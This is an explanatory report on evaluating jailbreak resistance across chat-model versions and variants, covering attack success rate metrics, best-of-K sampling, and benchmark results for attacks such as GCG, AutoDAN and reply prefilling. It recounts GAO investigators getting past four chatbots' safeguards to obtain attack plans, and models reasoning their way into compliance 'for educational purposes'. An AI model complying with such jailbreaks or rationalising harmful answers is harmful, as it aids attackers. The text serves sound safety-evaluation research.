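# Measuring whether the safety training of chat models holds across variants and versions

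## Safety training, jailbreaks, and the difference between a variant and a version

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. Developers rarely release a chat model in a single form. One name may cover a large model and a small one, a mode that reasons at length and a mode that answers at once, and compressed copies that run on less powerful hardware. A successor often follows within months, and outsiders publish retrained copies. People who buy, regulate or build on these models want to know whether the resistance to jailbreaks measured on one holds for the others.

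### From base model to chat model

Development begins with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. A base model contains a great deal of information, but it continues text rather than serving a user, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

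Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute published the data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or that another model scores highly.

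Safety data makes up a small share of the worked examples and the preference pairs. For the 7B Think model (seven billion weights, trained to reason before it answers), 89,642 of the 2,268,468 worked examples came from safety datasets, about 4%, as did 11,881 of the 200,000 preference pairs, about 6%. The reinforcement learning prompts fall under mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety.

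A safety preference pair can come from the model's own answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, the model writes three answers to each harmful prompt. If one is a refusal and another is unsafe, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected one. For the Think pairs, Ettinger and colleagues instead used a strong Qwen model to write every chosen response and a much weaker one to write every rejected response. Those pairs contrast general quality, so the chosen response is not guaranteed to be the safer one.

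Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how each training stage affected the safety of the 7B models. They sent the models harmful requests from the public SORRY-Bench set and had a Claude model label the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. Training on worked examples reduced this to 3.0% for the Instruct model, which answers without a reasoning trace. Preference training raised the rate again, and the finished model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the requests.

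### What safety training leaves in place

Safety training makes a model far more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with an apology, and less likely to give the answer that the base model might have given. The knowledge behind that answer mostly stays in the weights.

The best evidence that safety training doesn't erase a model's knowledge comes from successful jailbreaks. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that work across a range of malicious requests in every system they had tested. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They would have been poor if safety training had erased the knowledge.

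*The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' answers to culturally sensitive questions with human data for 16 countries. In some cases a model refused to answer, but the probabilities it assigned internally to the possible answers still matched the human data. The questions were sensitive, not dangerous, so the finding applies to weapons or malware only by analogy.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers an explanation for why refusal can be so shallow. Models' responses to harmful requests resemble one another much more than their responses to ordinary requests do, which suggests that a model learns refusal as a stock reply to a special case rather than as a broad skill. If that is right, an attacker only needs to make a harmful request look unlike the special case to avoid a refusal.

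Developers can keep some knowledge out of a model by filtering its pre-training data, before safety training begins. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pre-training data of gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which such filtering withstood malicious retraining ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities.

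### Jailbreaks, judges and the attack success rate

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that a model $M$ would normally refuse and applies a transformation $T$, such as wrapping it in a role-play or translating it. The model returns a response $R = M(T(P))$. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge compares the response with the original request and never sees the transformed one, because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable.

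The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds for the attacker:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{requests judged successful}}{\text{requests tried}}$$

If a tester sends 200 harmful requests under some attack and the judge counts 30 successes, the success rate is 15%. That rate applies only to that model under those conditions. Latif and colleagues note that their unsafe rate depends on the judge, the prompts, whether the model reasons first, and the sampling settings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) similarly notes that how well a defence appears to work depends on how the tester defines and detects a success.

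### The model and the service

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful output. Safety training is one of them, and it changes the model's weights. The others are input and output filters, monitors, and account controls, which operate outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

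Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, while a hosted service normally adds other safeguards. For this reason, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card, and warned that some developers would have to add safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. The trained refusals can also be removed once the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques do this cheaply, and the developer can't patch a copy that runs on somebody else's machine.

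Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic. Fable 5, which was released to the public, had safeguards that handed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with safeguards lifted in some areas. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has classifiers (small models that sort requests) that can decline a request, and Mythos 5 does not.

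A failed attack on Fable 5 is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have refused, a classifier may have intervened, or Opus 4.8 may have written the reply. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers struggled to tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark was 100%.

Researchers who want to study trained refusals alone tend to use open weights. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much an added guardrail contributes to refusals, used them to rule out hidden moderation by a vendor. It also counted empty replies as refusals, to allow for filtering by hosting companies. That is sensible for measuring a service, but it credits the model with blocks that may have come from the host's filter.

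### Variants and versions

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under a shared name. A version is a release that replaces or follows an earlier one. A variant is a model that differs from others in the same release, such as in size.

Alibaba's Qwen family includes both versions and variants. Qwen-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B are successive versions, while Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on is a variant of Qwen3-8B. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested all four on one public set of harmful requests. Each responded safely at least 94.8% of the time when the requests were plain. Under jailbreaks, the rate of safe responses fell to 79.0% for Qwen-7B-Chat, 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 75.6% for Qwen3-8B and 52.0% for the thinking variant. A tester who sent only plain requests would have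 seen little difference between the four. Safety under attack also did not consistently rise or fall with newer versions, though this result comes from one benchmark with one collection of attacks.

The table lists the ways two members of a family can differ. Where the last column shows that the weights are identical, training cannot explain a difference in behaviour.

| Difference | What changes | Example | Same weights? |
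|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A later model follows an earlier one | Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | No |
| Size | The number of weights | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | No |
| Reasoning setting | How much the model writes out before it answers | Qwen3 with thinking on and off | Yes for a switch; no for separately trained models such as Olmo 3 Think and Instruct |
| Compression | The number of bits that store each weight | A 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy | The same weights, rounded |
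| Fine-tuning | Further training on new data, often by outsiders | Qwen2.5-3B and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on it | No |
| Distillation | A student model trains on a teacher's outputs | DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No |
| Modality | The kinds of input the model accepts | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3-VL 32B, which also takes images | Usually no |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's message | One model with and without a safety instruction | Yes |
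| Surrounding filters | Classifiers and routing outside the model | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Yes |

Some cases are hard to classify. The distilled model in the table is a Qwen model trained with a DeepSeek teacher, so it arguably belongs to both families. A single multimodal model can also behave like several models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that resistance to jailbreaks varies with the language of the prompt and with whether the attack includes an image.

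Real pairs of models also tend to differ in more than one respect. Latif and colleagues ran the two smaller Qwen3 models at 16 bits and the two larger ones at 4 bits, so comparing the smaller models with the larger ones also compares levels of compression. Their comparison of thinking on and off within each size avoids this problem because everything else stays fixed. The safety training itself may also change in kind between versions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers proposed rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within policy, instead of training models on a binary choice between refusing and complying.

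A new version can behave differently without new safety data. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B was made by extending the earlier Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same dataset. The score on the institute's safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

### One model tested, many models judged

The question of whether safety training holds across models arose in 2023, when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and rival chat models were all available and researchers could try the same trick on several of them. Xu and colleagues recall that role-play and hidden instructions were enough to get round the safety policies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. *JailMeter* (2026) later re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer releases, most clearly within a model family. However, larger models were better at carrying out elaborate prompts,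 so they could be more susceptible once an attack got past their refusals.

Testers examine one model, but readers want conclusions about a family, a successor or a training method. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities but did not test the smaller gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the accompanying paper, calls the larger model "gpt-oss for simplicity", although the tests used a near-final checkpoint. This shortcut is fair for capabilities, because the stronger model's results give a rough upper limit for the weaker one.

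A larger model's refusal scores don't guarantee that a smaller model will be at least as safe. OpenAI tested both sizes against known jailbreaks, and the smaller model scored lower in all four categories. On requests about non-violent crime, 4.0% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 2.1% for the larger model. The gaps are no more than two percentage points and may be partly noise.

Conclusions about whether a successor is safer depend on what is measured and which model it is compared with. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it improved on Mythos 5 in misaligned behaviour overall, but that it cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of the company's recent models.

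Conclusions about a training method are the most likely to be wrong, because chance also affects which jailbreaks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained the same way can fail on different attacks. A jailbreak that works on one model but not another therefore does not by itself show that their developers trained them differently.

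## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Suppose a developer reports that an attack succeeded on 12% of harmful requests against last year's model and on 5% against this year's. Both figures may be accurate, but most readers will conclude that the new model resists attackers better in general. Whether the figures support that conclusion depends on what each one measures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They liken the problem to a badly designed medical trial. No one would call a treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the standard treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Studies of jailbreaks often contain a mismatch of this kind, and it is harder to spot because both numbers are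 called attack success rates.

### The probability behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. Three choices define that probability:

- a success criterion $s$, which settles what kind of response counts as harmful compliance with a request;
- a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of requests, meaning the population of harmful requests that the tester wants to draw conclusions about;
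- a set of attack conditions $\mathcal{C}$, such as what the attacker knows, which resources the attacker has and how many attempts the attacker gets.

As before, let an attack $T$ turn a harmful request $P$ into a prompt for a model $M$. With one attempt per request, the probability is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(M(T(P)), P) = 1 \,\right]$$

In words, $\alpha$ is the chance that the attack gets a harmful answer to a request picked at random from the population.

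Testers can't observe $\alpha$ directly. They estimate it with the measured rate, which uses a finite list of requests in place of the population and a judge in place of the success criterion. The criterion itself can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

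They then give two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, for example, fails this condition. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its own probability. Testing more requests reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

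The choice of requests can make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities from a public test set against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, but seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety. The judge can also make a comparison invalid by erring more often on one model's answers, which can make two equally safe models look different.

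Running the same test on every version helps, but it doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer includes a public benchmark in a new version's training data, it no longer measures the same thing. This is a particular risk with successive versions, because a benchmark that exposed the old model's weaknesses was available while the developer was training the new one. An identical test isn't always necessary either. To compare toxic speech in a service's English and French answers, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language.

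### One attempt or many

Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The measured rate of harmful answers therefore depends on how many tries each request gets. A one-shot rate allows one response per request, while a best-of-$K$ rate counts a request as broken if any of $K$ attempts produces a harmful answer.

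If each attempt on some request has probability $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If a single attempt on a model succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 90 attempts on the same model will succeed at least once about 60% of the time. With 392 attempts on that model, the probability rises to $1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98$.

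In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control randomness in the response. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined how each rate was produced. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues took eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and then took a single response to the final string.

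So 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger attack, but we can't conclude that from these numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would try 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search and count the attack as successful on a request if any of them worked. This would equalise the number of responses but not the computing power used, because GCG also needs computing power to search for the strings.

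They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. They took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, the success probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These small increases hardly affect the average, but they make at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

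Their most striking result came without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified requests from another published study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%, though the studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The 160 requests also included the political ones described above, along with others that were harmless, and the original study had already found a success rate of 31% on a single attempt without any attack. The 83% is therefore better evidence of how much repetition raises the success rate than of how dangerous Llama 2 is.

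Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 50 requests from a different set and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. In their baseline test, none of the plain requests to Llama 2 7B succeeded. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, a judge that only checks for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, and a stricter judge counted half. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 gives a judge 100 chances to make a mistake. Even so, a single refusal was weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

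### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

The formula above converts a one-shot rate into a best-of-$K$ rate only if every request has the same success probability. Real requests differ, so the best-of-$K$ rate also depends on how the probabilities vary between them. In an invented example, an attack on the old version of a model always succeeds on 10% of requests and never succeeds on the rest. On the new version, each attempt has an 8% chance of success on every request. The new version looks slightly safer on a one-shot test, at 8% compared with 10%, but with 20 attempts per request its rate rises to 81% while the old version's stays at 10%.

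Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes random changes to the text of a request was behind its rival with one attempt and ahead by the fifteenth. They model the probabilities across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, here $a$ and $b$. When $K$ is large, this gives

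$$\text{best-of-}K \text{ rate} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, K^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks in proportion to $K^{-a}$. If half of them have survived 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, about 20% will survive 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted best-of-1,000 rates with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and request set, so a tester can't carry them over from one version to the next.

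Treating attempts as independent is also an assumption. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out that the cumulative success rate grows differently for near-copies of one prompt, independently sampled changes, and attacks that adapt to earlier refusals. It recommends reporting the rate per attempt as well as the cumulative rate. An attack that spreads a request over several messages is a different threat, and no formula converts its success rate into a one-shot rate.

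The table lists five quantities that researchers have reported or proposed as attack success rates. Here $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, "mean" is the average over requests $i$, $k$ indexes the attempts, and $\tau$ is one attack from a set.

| Quantity | What counts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | The only response succeeds | $\text{mean}_i\; s_i$ |
| Best-of-$K$ | At least one of $K$ responses succeeds | $\text{mean}_i\, \max_k\; s_{i,k}$ |
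| Any attack from a set | At least one attack works on the request | $\text{mean}_i\, \max_\tau\; s_{i,\tau}$ |
| Best single attack | The attack with the highest overall rate works on the request | $\max_\tau\, \text{mean}_i\; s_{i,\tau}$ |
| All-of-$K$ | Every one of $K$ responses succeeds | $\text{mean}_i\, \min_k\; s_{i,k}$ |

"Any attack from a set" and "best single attack" differ only in whether the maximum over attacks is taken before or after averaging over requests, but the gap can be large. If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, any-attack gives 100% and best-single-attack gives 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues report that both appear in the literature as "Top-1". The all-of-$K$ rate comes from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies how dependable an attack is. An attack with a 90% chance on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once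 in ten tries, but it succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time.

What a comparison shows also depends on how the tester developed the attack. If the tester tuned it on the old version and replayed it unchanged on the new one, a drop in the success rate may show only that the attack doesn't transfer.

### Four meanings of "reliable across versions"

Matching the conditions makes the rates comparable, but it leaves open what pattern of rates would count as good news. Let $r_v$ be the attack success rate of variant or version $v$, one of $V$ under test, with everything else the same. Let $b_v(i, \tau)$ be 1 if attack $\tau$ breaks request $i$ on $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v = 0$ be the reference model, such as the original release. "Reliable" could then mean any of the following:

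- The average rate is low: $\frac{1}{V}\sum_v r_v \le t$ for some limit $t$.
- The spread is small: $\max_v r_v - \min_v r_v \le d$ for some tolerance $d$.
- The worst variant's rate is low: $\max_v r_v \le t$.
- Nothing newly succeeds: $b_v(i, \tau) \le b_0(i, \tau)$ for every request, attack and variant.

The table below, with invented figures, applies these to three model families, each with an original model, a compressed copy and a reasoning variant. The tester sends 100 requests to each model using a single attack. The last column counts requests that break the compressed copy or the reasoning variant but not the original.

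| Family | Original | Compressed | Reasoning | Average | Spread | Worst | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 12% | 5% | 11 points | 12% | 10 |
| B | 30% | 29% | 28% | 29% | 2 points | 30% | 0 |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 4% | 6 |

If the limit is 10% for the average and for the worst variant, and 5 points for the spread, Family A has an acceptable average because two resistant models offset a weak one, but it fails every other test. Family B is very consistent, and nothing newly succeeds, but an attacker gets through on nearly a third of requests with any of its models. Family C passes on average, spread and worst variant, but its models fail on different requests, so fixing the original's four known failures would leave six others open in its siblings.

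Family C also shows that an attacker can succeed more often than the worst variant's failure rate. Each of the three models fails on only four requests out of 100, but an attacker with access to all three can send every request to each of them and get at least one failure on ten of the 100. Trying several variants raises the attacker's chances much as trying one model several times does.

Some of the meanings imply others. A low rate for the worst variant guarantees a low average, since an average can't exceed its largest member. If nothing that failed on the original succeeds on a variant, no variant has a higher rate than the original, so a low rate on the original guarantees a low rate on the rest. A small spread doesn't guarantee safety, since the rates could all be high.

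Published results rarely allow a reader to check all four. For the four Qwen models in the previous section, the average rate of safe responses under jailbreaks is 60.5%, but no model's own rate is close to that, and the spread is 43.6 points. A reader can't tell from these rates whether any request failed on an earlier model but succeeded on a later one. Checking that requires the results for each request on each model, so testers need to save them.

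The right meaning depends on the decision. A company that will use only the compressed copy needs that copy's rate and can ignore the family average. If attackers can choose among the variants, the worst one matters most, along with the requests that break at least one of them. A researcher who wants to use a result from one variant to predict the others needs the spread to be small. A developer about to replace a model in a running product will probably care most about attacks that newly succeed, because a better average does little for a customer who relied on a safeguard that no longer works.

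### Proving that a jailbreak exists

A tester who only wants to show that a jailbreak exists doesn't need a rate, because a single success proves it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing that looks only for examples of bad behaviour from their criticism, and describe it as a type of existence proof. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single success doesn't establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

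The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran tests of this kind in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how staff covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. Two of the platforms produced information for a bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards of all four reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was feasible, a far more demanding success criterion than a judge model's verdict.

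ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested four platforms once each, assigning each at random to one of two scenarios. All four helped to plan an attack, which disproves any claim that these services can't. The tests do not provide a success rate for harmful requests in general, because two scenarios are too few to represent them. The results can't be used to rank the companies either, because no platform faced both scenarios and the investigators did not disclose which platform produced which result.

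The test also had no fixed number of attempts. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, says that the investigators improvised after prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms. Their rule was to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. A test with such a rule can show that a persistent person gets through, but its result depends heavily on that person's persistence and skill.

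The result depends heavily on the unit of counting. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the whole exchange as one test, and that test succeeded. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a similar defence from a company that GAO did not name. The company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts into equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something less harmful. Both ways of counting may be accurate, but the result of the whole exchange is more relevant to someone worried about a determined attacker.

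All four companies told GAO that their products have improved since the tests. If new investigators reran the tests once on the current versions and failed, that wouldn't confirm the improvement, since they might have been less inventive. Confirming it would take many scenarios and repeated runs under the same rules, ideally on the old versions as well. But one counterexample can be enough to disprove a claim of reliability. For example, a request that reliably fails on the old version and succeeds on the new one under the same attack disproves the claim that no request that used to fail now succeeds.

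### The sentence to complete before testing

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing down the target before collecting any data. The tester should be able to fill every gap in this sentence:

> For each of [models and their settings], we will estimate how often [attacker], with [number] attempts per request, gets a response that meets [success criterion] on [population of requests]. We will call the models reliable if [one of the four meanings, with its limit].

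A company that wants to replace a model with its compressed copy might write: "We will test the 16-bit original and its 4-bit copy, both at the default temperature and without a system prompt. For each model, we will estimate how often a person with no access to the weights gets usable instructions when asking for help with fraud, using a fixed set of ten public jailbreaks and five attempts with each. We will call the models reliable if both rates are below 5%."

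## Choosing which variants to test

A popular release has too many variants to test them all, so a test plan has to name the models it covers. Two sizes, two thinking settings and three levels of compression make twelve combinations, and people outside the company can add more by retraining the models. A tester with a limited budget has to guess which changes are likely to affect refusals.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. The researchers tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion weights. They used five public sets of harmful requests, two of which together include 56 jailbreak techniques. They added four attacks that supply text resembling a model's own reasoning. Two of these put the text at the end of the user's message, and two put it at the start of the model's reply,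 which some services let users write. A judge model voted nine times on each response. The researchers counted a response as unsafe if its reasoning or final answer contained harmful content.

The GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 families resisted attacks best, and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Mistral v0.3 and Seed-OSS resisted them worst. The ranking alone can't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning ability and training matter more than size or architecture, because the 32 models differ in many ways at once. The ranking also uses each model's worst result across the added attacks, and models with a thinking switch had about twice as many chances to do badly because results from both settings counted. The study's comparisons between closely related models are more useful for choosing variants.

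### Size

A larger model may recognise a disguised harmful request that a smaller one would miss, but *JailMeter* found that larger models can be better at carrying out an elaborate jailbreak. A developer may also train its small models differently from its large ones.

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested the same four attacks on Qwen3 at four sizes, with thinking off and on. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. In each cell, the rate with thinking off comes first.

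| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (searches for a suffix) | 73.3% / 90.2% | 5.6% / 33.3% | 1.0% / 6.2% | 0.8% / 9.2% |
| ICA (adds an example of compliance) | 95.0% / 97.3% | 75.6% / 55.2% | 0.6% / 3.1% | 0.2% / 3.3% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | 82.9% / 97.1% | 91.9% / 98.1% | 49.2% / 70.8% | 22.9% / 40.2% |
| Virtual Context (misuses special markers) | 78.7% / 82.7% | 10.8% / 13.1% | 0.0% / 2.1% | 0.4% / 2.1% |

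The smallest model had almost no resistance, and the 4B and 8B models had a good deal. The 1.7B model's resistance depends on the attack. With thinking off, it looks nearly as resistant as the 8B model under GCG, but AutoDAN succeeded against it on 91.9% of requests.

Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 distilled families the larger models tended to be more vulnerable. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of all 32 models, although OpenAI's tests had put it slightly behind the larger GPT-OSS model. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also found that the smallest model in each family was best at resisting one unusual attack, in which the researchers inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into the model's reasoning.

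The studies may disagree partly because they covered different ranges of model size. Much of the improvement in Yang's results comes below 4B, and Li and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 3B. Very small models are therefore worth testing separately. Above a few billion weights, size is a poor guide to which sibling is weaker.

### Reasoning on or off

A model that reasons before it answers can work out that a request is harmful, but it can also generate a justification for complying.

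*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports a larger drop in safe responses with thinking on for Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B than for Qwen3-8B. Under the same six jailbreak techniques, Pangu's rate fell from 84.3% to 42.1%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 75.6% to 52.0%. On plain requests, Pangu's rate was 99.8% with thinking off and 75.0% with it on. On HarmBench, a second set of requests, Qwen3-8B's rate under attack fell from 64.3% to 41.9% with thinking on. On AdvBench, a system prompt that described the model as a safe assistant raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 98.8% with thinking off and 90.8% with it on, which narrowed the gap between the two settings.

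In Yang's results, too, thinking raised the success rate in 15 of the table's 16 comparisons. (Yang also reports HarmBench results, but the AutoDAN figures there are almost identical to the AdvBench ones, which may be a copying error.) In many successful attacks, the model described the request as illegal or unethical in its reasoning, then answered it for "educational purposes". *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because reasoning models without added safety training follow a pattern that puts solving the query first, even when the query is harmful.

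Other studies found that reasoning helps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and scored OpenAI's o-series models on the worst tenth of their responses to each request. With few exceptions, the models resisted better when they reasoned more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so a model had to combine them to infer the aim. The rate of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

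Training probably explains much of the conflict. When Li and colleagues tested jailbreaks on models whose thinking can be switched on or off, thinking helped both GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air, but hurt the Qwen3 models and openPangu. The two models in the few-shot study belong to the families that thinking hurt, so their results are a poor guide to reasoning models in general.

An apparent safety benefit can also come from refusing more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared 32 responses with thinking on and 32 with thinking off for each harmful or harmless prompt. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, thinking tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think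 and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more, so no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues could also predict the final outcome from a model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, which suggests that the reasoning often elaborates on an outcome that is already likely.

Results also depend on whether the judge counts harmful reasoning. Li and colleagues tested four models on SORRY-Bench with thinking on and off. With thinking off, an average of 9.3% of responses were unsafe. With thinking on, the average was 16.3% when both reasoning and answers counted, but only 10.8% when answers alone did. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split when they lengthened the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Judged on its answers, Qwen3-8B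 refused about 70% of harmful requests throughout. When the judge looked at the reasoning instead, the refusal scores of the models they tested fell by 20–40%. Counting the reasoning doesn't explain every gap, since Qwen3-32B's answers alone were unsafe 13.3% of the time with thinking on and 7.0% with it off.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of attack. Reasoning consistently helped when the attacker wrote the start of the reply. Under the stronger version of that attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses on AdvBench in its slow thinking mode, while 35.2% of its responses were unsafe in its fast mode.

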